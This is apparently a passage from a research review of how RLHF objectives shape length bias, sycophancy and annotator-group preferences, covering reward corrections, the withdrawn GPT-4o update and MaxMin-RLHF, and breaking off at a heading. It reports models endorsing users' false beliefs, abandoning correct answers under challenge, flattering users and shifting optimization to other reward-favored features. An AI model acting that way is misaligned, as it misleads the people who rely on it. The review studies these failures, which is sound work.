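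Zhao and colleagues then used the reward models to label pairs for DPO. The correction shortened the Gemma policy's average response from 267 to 189 tokens and Qwen's from 254 to 174. Length-adjusted win rates rose from 57.4 to 59.5 percent for Gemma and from 58.6 to 62.2 percent for Qwen. They acknowledge that people may want detail, in which case removing all correlation with length removes part of a legitimate preference.

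Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the training data instead. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, and trained the reward model to keep rejecting it. About 1,000 such counterexamples lowered the reward models' preference for longer versions by 15.2 points, to about 45 percent, with no visible loss on a general benchmark. Disagreement with people about length fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. The method reduced the preference for longer responses, but it may not have improved the reward models' judgment of when length is warranted. It worked better for vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.7 points.

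A more general approach is to make the reward model discard information it does not need. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compresses each response into an internal summary that retains what predicts the preference labels and as little else as possible. The resulting reward models generalized better to unfamiliar benchmarks. But if annotators favor long answers, length predicts the labels, so the objective does not train the reward model to discard it. The approach is therefore better suited to removing accidental correlations than biases that most annotators share.

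Correcting the reward and raising α can work together. When 55 percent of labels favor the longer answer, the reward gap is 0.20. If a correction removed three quarters of that gap, a model trained the standard way with β at 0.1 would give the longer answer 62 percent of the time instead of 88 percent. With α at 0.2, the figure would be 56 percent, provided the entropy term did not favor length.

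### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

Removing one bias from a reward can make the policy rely more on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model and a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, doing four runs at each level. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

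| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark did not change, so a developer who checked only that and response length would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without a penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues argue that optimization shifted from length to confidence, another feature that reward models favor. A simpler mechanism may have contributed, since expressing doubt takes words and a per-word penalty discourages it. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so the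 size of the effect could differ with other models.

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of responses, but the policy trained on the corrected reward writes different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set alone, even one that uses the true reward, can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias or removed something useful. To tell them apart, developers have to examine what the new policy writes and measure features other than the one they corrected. None of the 30 published corrections in the survey by Lamparth and colleagues came with enough information to make this distinction.

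They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all responses to a set of general instructions, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter text, and in three of them this negative correlation was stronger than the original positive one. When one of the corrected models chose the best of several answers to grade-school math problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

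Raising α does not redirect pressure from one feature of the reward to another in this way, because it scales them all down equally.

Length is also correlated with agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal dispute. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore make models more sycophantic, although sycophancy did not change significantly in their training runs.

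## Sycophancy

Sycophancy here means endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the example of a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. A sycophantic response tells the user they are right, while a corrective one explains that muscle cannot become fat. The definition excludes mistakes that a model would make without a hint from the user. It also excludes agreement with a user who is right, as well as flattery and emotional support, which many researchers count as sycophancy. Sycophancy is harder to measure than length because someone has to decide whether the belief was false.

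### What annotators prefer

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues provided the first strong evidence that preference data are biased toward sycophancy. After adjusting for truthfulness and other qualities, they found that annotators were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs.

Later work suggests the preference for agreeable responses is modest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how strongly each response in three preference datasets validated the user's claims. The last column of the table shows the share of labels that favored the more agreeable response, excluding ties.

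| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Label share for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

If the starting model produces both kinds of response equally often, standard training with a β of 0.1 would turn a 59 percent share of the labels into 97 percent of the output. But much of this agreement is warranted. When users made valid factual claims, annotators preferred the more agreeable response about 14 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the margin was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 points in HH-RLHF and −2 points in Community Alignment.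 Whether annotators favor sycophancy in the strict sense therefore depends on who they are and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even when annotators have good reasons to prefer agreement, as in a dataset full of valid claims, training on their choices may teach a model to agree in general.

Language models that replace human annotators may favor sycophantic answers more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion and compared a neutral answer to each with a more flattering, agreeable one. People chose the agreeable answer about half the time and reward models slightly less often, but three commercial models acting as judges chose it 75 to 85 percent of the time. Developers who relied on such judges would give the data a strong majority preference that people do not have.

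A judging model's instructions can also affect sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from judges whose grading criteria either emphasized or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasizing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points relative to suppressing them. The researchers had picked the values most likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised sycophancy and sometimes lowered it.

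### When optimization raises sycophancy

A preference for agreement in the data does not by itself determine how a trained model behaves. Shapira and colleagues work out how the preference affects behavior, starting from the optimal policy under the usual KL penalty. Their β is the inverse of this report's, so the formulas below are converted.

Let A be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The covariance theorem gives the change in the agreement rate from the starting model to the trained policy:

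change = Cov(A, exp(reward/β)) / average of exp(reward/β)

The covariance and the average both run over the starting model's own responses. Training multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/β), so agreement rises exactly when agreeing responses tend to have larger multipliers. Because A takes only two values, the numerator equals

p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀)

Here p is the starting model's agreement rate, M₁ is the average multiplier among its agreeing responses, and M₀ is the average among its corrections. The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never agrees. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is nearly immune to amplification. But this immunity weakens quickly. At a β of 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.2 for agreement raises the agreement rate from 1 percent to 7 percent.

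Under weak optimization, meaning a large β, the change is approximately

p × (1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing responses − average reward of corrections) / β

This yields the reward-gap condition that weak optimization raises sycophancy if agreeing responses score higher on average. Strong optimization can reduce sycophancy even then, because the exponential heavily weights the highest scores. In a variant of a counterexample from the paper, suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and 10% score 3. Corrections average only 0.3, so weak optimization (β = 2) raises agreement. Under strong optimization (β = 0.1), the corrections that score 3 outweigh all other responses, and agreement almost disappears.

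Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap back to annotators using mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing response and one correction. Only these pairs can show which kind of response annotators favor. For each pair, the researchers take the log-odds that an annotator prefers the agreeing response, then average them over pairs drawn from the starting model. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and data are unlimited, this mixed-pair bias statistic equals the average reward gap.

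The statistic can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60 percent of the time, while the tenth wins only 1 percent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 percent of all comparisons. But the log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, which gives an average of −0.09. Weak optimization would therefore reduce sycophancy, because the few responses that nearly all annotators reject outweigh the many slight preferences for agreement.

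When no set of scores can reproduce the annotators' choices, the statistic still predicts the direction if it is large enough. If all preference probabilities are between 10 and 90 percent and the average fitting error is one percentage point, the statistic must exceed 0.11, which is equivalent to a label share of about 53 percent.

Annotators might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. People in Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions, and the large margin for invalid moral claims there fits the conjecture. But the three datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

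### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, lets a reward model shape the output without further training. A larger N has much the same effect as a smaller β. Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in agreement = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the fraction of the model's responses that score no higher than the response in question. Raising U to a high power leaves weight only on the top of the ranking.

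Suppose that 30 percent of a model's responses endorse the false belief and that all of them outscore every correction. Best-of-4 selection then endorses the belief whenever at least one of the four draws does, which happens 76 percent of the time. With sixteen draws, the rate rises to 99.7 percent. If every correction scored higher instead, best-of-4 selection would endorse the belief only when all four draws did, which happens less than 1 percent of the time. The size of the score gap doesn't matter, so selection can amplify even a negligible preference. The effect is smaller in practice because the scores of endorsements and corrections overlap.

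### How often reward models favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such reward gaps are by adding pressure from the user to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user doubted the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 responses.

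The agreeing responses had a higher average score than the corrections on 30 to 40 percent of prompts. This proportion was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers next applied best-of-N selection to a separate Llama 3 model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. As the theory predicts, sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on those where it favored correction. A PPO-trained version of the model was more sycophantic overall than the supervised one.

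The 30 to 40 percent figure is uncertain for several reasons. The instruction to support the user may have made the responses warmer or more confident in style, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have responded partly to that. They did not control for length. Some prompts contained no clear falsehood. One asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, and in one of the listed templates the user proposes the correct answer. The reward models were also small by current standards. The test of direction is more convincing than the proportion because it used responses from a different model, written without the two instructions.

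### What weaker optimization would change

The choice of objective is less obvious here than it was for length, because the reward can favor agreement on some prompts and correction on others. The following figures are calculated rather than observed, and assume that the starting model endorses the false belief 30 percent of the time and that the two kinds of response differ in reward by 0.2, equivalent to a 55–45 split among annotators. The reward favors agreement on 35 percent of prompts and correction on the rest. As in earlier calculations, this one treats each kind of response as a single text.

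| Objective | Agreement where the reward favors it | Agreement where the reward favors correction | Average over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Standard training, β = 0.1 | 76% | 5.5% | 30% |
| Stronger KL penalty, β = 1 | 34% | 26% | 29% |
| Soft Preference Learning, β = 0.1, α = 0.2 | 64% | 19% | 35% |
| Soft Preference Learning, β = 0.1, α = 1 | 53% | 43% | 46% |
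| Preference matching (β = 0, α = 1) | 55% | 45% | 49% |

Standard training barely changes average sycophancy, but it makes the model reliably wrong on some prompts and reliably right on others. Weakening the optimization by raising β to 1 removes most of the added sycophancy but also most of the added corrections.

The averages of 30 and 29 percent are close because the assumed 35 percent is near the break-even point. If the reward favored agreement on 30 percent of prompts, standard training would average 27 percent and the stronger penalty 28 percent. At 40 percent, the averages would be 34 and 29 percent. The measured range of 30 to 40 percent is therefore too wide to show which is better, even under these simple assumptions.

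An entropy bonus does worse on sycophancy than a stronger KL penalty because it also weakens the starting model's tendency to correct the user. With α at 0.2, the bonus would lower average sycophancy relative to standard training only if the reward favored agreement on more than about 54 percent of prompts. Under preference matching, 45 percent of answers endorse the false belief even where most annotators preferred the correction.

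The result depends on the starting model. If the starting model endorsed the false belief 90 percent of the time, the average endorsement rate would be 70 percent after standard training and 54 percent after Soft Preference Learning with α at 1. An entropy bonus would then reduce sycophancy, because it would weaken a tendency to endorse the false belief instead of a tendency to reject it.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

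In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. These behaviors go beyond endorsing false beliefs, but the training problem is the same.

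The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favor agreeable responses. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

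OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. Those reactions had the same weakness as the thumbs-up ratings, since both recorded what people liked at the time.

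The calculation above suggests how adding a single signal could have such a visible effect. If a change in the mix of rewards moved the gap from 0.2 in favor of correction to 0.2 in favor of agreement, standard training at a β of 0.1 would raise sycophancy on those prompts from 5.5 to 76 percent. Preference matching would raise it only from 45 to 55 percent, but the matched model would already have been highly sycophantic before the update. OpenAI's account gives neither the reward weights nor the strength of any penalty, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

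### A penalty aimed at agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that leaves useful pressure in place. They require that training not raise agreement with a false belief above the starting model's rate. Among all policies that meet this condition, they choose the one closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum, as measured by KL divergence. They prove that exactly one such policy exists and that developers can reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of each agreeing response, where

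λ = β × ln(M₁ / M₀), or zero if this is negative

In the example, setting λ to 0.2 on prompts where the reward favors agreement cancels the gap and brings sycophancy back down from 76 to 30 percent. On the other prompts, λ is zero and sycophancy stays at 5.5 percent. The average falls to 14 percent, well below that of any objective in the table. Like the reward corrections for length, the penalty changes only one feature of the reward.

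Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of compute, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts. It guarantees only that average sycophancy does not rise. In the example, standard training raises the average by less than 0.2 percentage points, so a λ of about 0.002 is enough to prevent the increase. With that λ, sycophancy would still be about 76 percent on the prompts where the reward favors agreement. Developers who use the single penalty would need a stricter target than the theorem's.

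Either version needs a reliable detector of agreement, which could be a language model judge, a small classifier or a probe on the model's activations. Agreement is hard to detect because users often imply a belief without stating it, and a response can endorse a belief through what it leaves out. Training against an imperfect detector rewards the policy for responses that the detector misjudges. Developers must also identify which beliefs are false, or the penalty will discourage agreement with users who are right.

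Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. It is still unclear whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than cruder versions. The penalty could be combined with an entropy bonus, but it would then have to be larger. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, holding sycophancy at 30 percent on the prompts that favor agreement requires a λ of 0.96 instead of 0.2.

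### Sycophancy that annotators did not ask for

The penalty limits sycophancy to the starting model's level, which may already be high. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families on three sycophancy benchmarks after every training stage. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The supervised fine-tuned models already scored at least 92 percent as high as they did after preference training. However, some of their fine-tuning examples came from other companies' models that had already had preference training, so annotators' preferences may have entered through those examples.

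Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two sycophantic behaviors arise at different stages of training. When a prompt contained someone's claim about the answer, every base model shifted toward that claim, and shifted further when the speaker was described as a professor than as unreliable. Abandoning a correct answer after the user objected arose mostly in post-training. It was largely absent from base models, but every post-trained version did it more than its base model. A KL penalty could preserve the first behavior because it is already present in base models.

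Preference training can also produce sycophancy when the labels mostly favor responses that avoid it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined the preference data for Olmo 3. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred response just 10.6 percent of the time. DPO still made the model more sycophantic. In a test on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly, the researchers challenged each answer without naming an alternative. The model switched to a wrong answer 12.5 percent of the time before DPO and 31.6 percent after it.

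The paper attributes the increase to the models that wrote the responses. In about half the data, a large Qwen model wrote every preferred response and a very small one wrote every rejected response. The large model gave in to challenges 13.6 percent of the time and the small one 0.6 percent. In 15 training runs with different pairs of writers, the ratio between the two writers' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels for the original pair cut the trained model's rate to 0.6 percent, but also badly reduced its accuracy. DPO apparently taught the model to resemble one writer and differ from the other, including in behaviors that no individual example displayed.

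This result is compatible with the small average effect that Yang and colleagues report, because the tests put different amounts of pressure on the model. On a benchmark with four increasingly forceful rebuttals, Yang and colleagues saw sycophancy rise from 60.5 to 63.8 percent in the same model. When Blank and colleagues had the user name a specific wrong answer, the model gave in about 97 percent of the time before DPO, which left little room for an increase, and about as often afterward. The source of the DPO responses also matters. Tülu 3, whose responses came from a varied pool of models, became slightly less sycophantic.

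For such data, the share of labels that favor sycophantic responses does not predict how sycophantic the trained model will be, because the sycophancy comes from how training generalizes. The formulas for an entropy bonus and preference matching give the optimal probabilities for a given set of rewards, so they cannot show whether either method would reduce this generalization.

### The missing test of diversity-preserving objectives

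No published experiment appears to have measured sycophancy under an entropy bonus or preference matching. Slocum and colleagues did not report it, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* tracked rewards and win rates instead.

Blank and colleagues made the nearest comparison, training the same Olmo 3 model with several objectives. Sycophancy reached 21.3 percent after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, 31.6 percent after DPO, and 39.2 percent after SimPO. SimPO is closely related to maximum-entropy RLHF, but it divides by length, so its equivalent entropy weight for a 200-token response is only 0.01 at the setting used here, far too low to preserve much variety. The result shows that removing the starting model from the objective does not prevent sycophancy, but the effect of a large entropy weight remains unknown.

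Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) take a different approach to a closely related question in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*. They trained four models to answer as 13 demographic groups do and measured seven forms of sycophancy. The changes varied by group and often ran in opposite directions, so averaging across the seven forms concealed most of the changes. DPO matched the groups' opinions better than supervised fine-tuning did and caused smaller shifts in the harmful directions. However, the training data rewarded only each group's most common answer, so the models did not learn the range of opinion within a group.

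A direct test would have to sample many responses to each prompt. Blank and colleagues, like many researchers, recorded only each model's most probable answer. At its optimum, Soft Preference Learning keeps responses in the same order of probability as standard training with the same β. On multiple-choice questions, a test that records only the most probable answer would therefore find no difference between the two methods, even if users who received sampled answers saw a large difference.

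## Whose preferences count: annotator groups and minority views

A response's label share depends on which groups the annotators come from. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write the pooled preference as a weighted average. If group u makes up a fraction η(u) of the annotators and prefers response A at a rate p(u), then

label share of A = sum over groups of η(u) × p(u)

A group with no annotators has a weight of zero, so its preferences have no effect on the labels.

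Suppose 20 percent of the public belongs to a group in which 90 percent of people prefer response A, while only 30 percent of people outside the group prefer it. Then 42 percent of the public prefers A. The table gives the results for three annotator pools when the starting model favors neither response.

| Group's share of the annotators | Label share of A | Standard training, β = 0.1 | Preference matching |
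|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.02% | 30% |
| 5% | 33% | 0.08% | 33% |
| 20% (as in the public) | 42% | 3.8% | 42% |

Preference matching reproduces the annotator pool's preferences, so its answers differ from public opinion exactly as much as the pool does. Hiring a representative pool is not enough on its own, because standard training turns a 42 percent preference for A into less than 4 percent of answers. Even with both a representative pool and preference matching, members of the group get A in only 42 percent of answers, although 90 percent of them prefer it.

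Outsiders usually cannot tell how skewed an annotator pool is. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) points out that little is known about who annotated most preference datasets.

### How groups of annotators differ

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender, scoring them on five-point scales for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. An uncensored 7-billion-parameter model wrote the responses and was sometimes instructed to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy.

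The table gives the statistically significant differences, after adjustment for the other characteristics and for country.

| Annotators | Compared with | Quality rated | Change in the odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | −18% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | −21% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | +28% |
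| Black | White | Emotional awareness | +44% |
| Black | White | Sensitivity | +58% |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | −41% |

The odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18 percent lower for men than for comparable women, which Ali and colleagues describe as men rating responses 18 percent less toxic. If a woman had a 50 percent chance of giving a higher rating, a comparable man would have a 45 percent chance.

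People within each group also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity ratings within the gender, political and ethnic groups. Demographic labels may therefore be weak predictors of an individual's ratings. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) cites a test by Orlikowski and colleagues in which demographic descriptions did not improve a model's predictions of individual annotators' ratings.

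To see how these differences affect a trained model, Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' responses from 0 to 1. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. Each change affected only the quality the annotators had rated.

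These small but fairly consistent effects confirm that the choice of annotators changes the model, but they don't show that one group's feedback is better. The judge applied a single standard of emotional awareness, which the researchers checked against two experts on 50 responses. Black and conservative participants had a different standard, and nobody asked them which of the trained models they found more emotionally aware.

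### Majority vote against kept disagreement

Each response had about three ratings, which differed 85.3 percent of the time. In another experiment, Ali and colleagues compared five ways of turning the toxicity ratings into training labels. The last column gives the change in toxicity relative to the same models without fine-tuning.

| Rule | Labels available for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
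| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rating chosen at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus only | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority vote did, which suggests that the minority labels were not mostly approvals of toxic text. When the minority are the people who object, keeping their preferences can make offensive responses less common. Suppose that 70 percent of annotators prefer a joke to a blander reply and 30 percent reject it as demeaning. A model given standard training at a β of 0.1 produces the joke 99.98 percent of the time, while one trained with preference matching produces it 70 percent of the time.

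The full-consensus result is weak evidence because requiring full consensus left about one twentieth as many labels as keeping every rating. The small training set alone could explain the poor performance.

Averaging is a better comparison with majority vote because it produced the same number of labels. It worked nearly as well as keeping every rating, so the number of labels cannot explain why majority vote did worse. The number of usable training pairs might still have differed, since DPO needs one response rated better than another. Averaging also hides disagreement. Ratings of 1, 1 and 5 average 2.3, which rounds to 2, the same label as three ratings of 2. The experiment therefore supports letting every rating influence the label, but provides less evidence about the value of keeping minority opinions separate.

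Ties also weaken the case against majority vote. Two annotators who disagree always tie, and so do three who choose three different points on the scale. The researchers broke ties at random, so many "majority" labels were just one randomly chosen person's rating. This would explain why majority vote did little better than random selection. With ten annotators per response, it might have done much better.

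Some of the benefit may come from recording how strong each judgment is. When Ali and colleagues kept every rating but merged the five points into three, the reduction in toxicity shrank from 0.242 to 0.225. With two categories, the reduction was 0.198, although that version also dropped the neutral ratings.

A more important limitation for output diversity is that the researchers set the temperature to 0, so each model chose the most probable token at every step. A model that would produce a toxic answer in one of ten samples could score as well as one that never would. The researchers also used DPO with all five rules, so the experiment compared ways of preparing labels under one objective. It provides good evidence that dissenting ratings can provide useful warnings about toxicity, but it does not test preference matching or an entropy bonus.

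### Disagreement over where hate begins

Annotators can agree that a post is harmful and still disagree about how serious it is. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts, each labeled by three annotators as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on about half of the posts. For 42.6 percent of the disputed posts in the test set, all the annotators saw some harm but split between "hate speech" and "offensive".

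The annotators also highlighted the words that led to their decisions. Of the pairs who labeled these posts differently, 73.1 percent highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that many of them had different thresholds for hate speech and had not simply misread the post, although three annotators per post are too few to rule out random or unstable labels.

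Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three classifiers. The first learned from the majority labels, the second from the share of annotators who chose each label, and the third from each annotator's labels separately, averaging the resulting predictions.

| Training labels | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Confidence when wrong about hate versus offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
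| Label shares | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Individual annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Preserving disagreement made the classifiers less overconfident but did not make them more accurate on disputed posts. This is roughly what one should expect, because measuring accuracy requires a single correct label for each post. When a post splits annotators two to one, it would be better to test whether the classifier predicts that split. The researchers acknowledge that the individual-annotator method also blends the minority's judgments back into an average. They suggest that reward models have the same problem but did not test any.

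### Dialect in reward models

A reward model can become biased against a dialect when few annotators speak it. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They translated 1,843 pairs of responses in a standard benchmark from mainstream English into African American Language, using rules validated by speakers and linguistics students.

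All 17 reward models identified the better response less often after translation. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 models. One reward model correctly favored a refusal when a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but favored a response that supplied a PIN when the same request omitted the word "is".

The reward models also scored replies in mainstream English higher than replies translated into African American Language, even when the user's prompt was in African American Language. For those prompts, the average gap was between 0.34 and 0.85 standard deviations. Awkward translation may account for some of this gap. On 2,365 human-written pairs, six reward models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. Those texts came mostly from social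 media and had no prompts, so they are a poor match for a conversation with an assistant.

Later results are also mixed. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models reasoning problems in both dialects, always paired with the same correct answer. Eight showed a significant difference, but all the effects were small and their direction depended on the task. Scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for the African American variety on logic and planning problems. When Yang presented words alone, those found only in the African American variety texts scored higher than those found only in the standard English texts.

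Yang changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer fixed. The resulting gap in scores would not change the policy if it were the same for every response to a prompt. Mire and colleagues compared two replies to the same prompt, so their results are more relevant to what a trained model would write.

Suppose a reply in African American Language receives 40 percent of the preference labels, but the starting model gives it a probability of 1 percent. With β at 0.1, standard training lowers that probability to 0.02 percent. Soft Preference Learning raises it to 1.3 percent with α at 0.2 and to 30 percent with α at 1, while preference matching raises it to 40 percent. A strong entropy bonus would therefore undo much of the suppression from both the starting model and standard training.

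The people who speak the dialect should decide whether 40 percent is the right target. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which African American Language speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable, and less trustworthy, than a mainstream one. A label share from an annotator pool without such speakers does not measure their preferences.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Some objectives use information about groups directly. MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, first trains a separate reward model for each group. If the groups are unknown, it assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its assigned annotators, and repeats. The policy then maximizes

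lowest average reward of any group − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

At each step, training finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy in that group's favor.

The experiments used simulated groups. In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated annotators with two conflicting sets of preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70 percent accuracy. When the other group outnumbered it ten to one, accuracy fell to 42 percent, which is worse than guessing. A policy trained with the second reward model won 55 percent of comparisons with the original model by the majority's standards and 45 percent by the minority's. A policy trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5 and 60 percent, respectively.

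In another test, 80 percent of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. When one kind of response can satisfy every group, the method need not make the output more varied.

The method behaves differently when no compromise exists. Suppose one group prefers A with log-odds g₁ and the other prefers B with log-odds g₂. If each group's two scores average zero, and the policy gives A with probability a, the groups' average rewards are

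(2a − 1) × g₁/2 and −(2a − 1) × g₂/2

Whenever one is positive, the other is negative, so the lower of the two is highest when a is one half. With an even starting model, the optimal MaxMin-RLHF policy therefore splits its output 50–50, whether the smaller group contains 40 percent of the annotators or 1 percent. Preference matching instead weights each group by its number of annotators.

The 50–50 result also depends on how developers put the groups' reward scores on a common scale, which preference data cannot determine. The data determine only the differences between scores within a group, but MaxMin-RLHF compares reward levels across groups, so adding a positive constant to one group's scores makes that group look better off.

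Small groups are a further difficulty because their reward models have little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that under MaxMin-RLHF the minority did roughly as well as the majority only once its share reached about 20 percent. Their alternative keeps the same objective but trains the reward models jointly. All groups share a layer that represents common traits, such as a taste for correct answers, and each group has its own weights on those traits. The shared layer learns from every annotation, so the minority's few annotations only have to determine that group's weights.

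The table gives the responses' average score by the minority's standards. With perfect knowledge of the rewards, the scores would be 0.81 for film reviews and 0.42 for math.

| Minority share | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, shared traits | Math, MaxMin | Math, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
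| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped whenever the minority was small, but separate reward models did better in math once the minority reached 15 percent. Mukherjee and colleagues also designed both tasks so that the two groups had a preference in common, for concise film reviews and correct math answers, which favors a method designed to find shared traits. A minority that had less in common with the majority would probably benefit less. A group absent from the data still gains nothing, because there are no annotations for estimating its weights.

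### Matching a population

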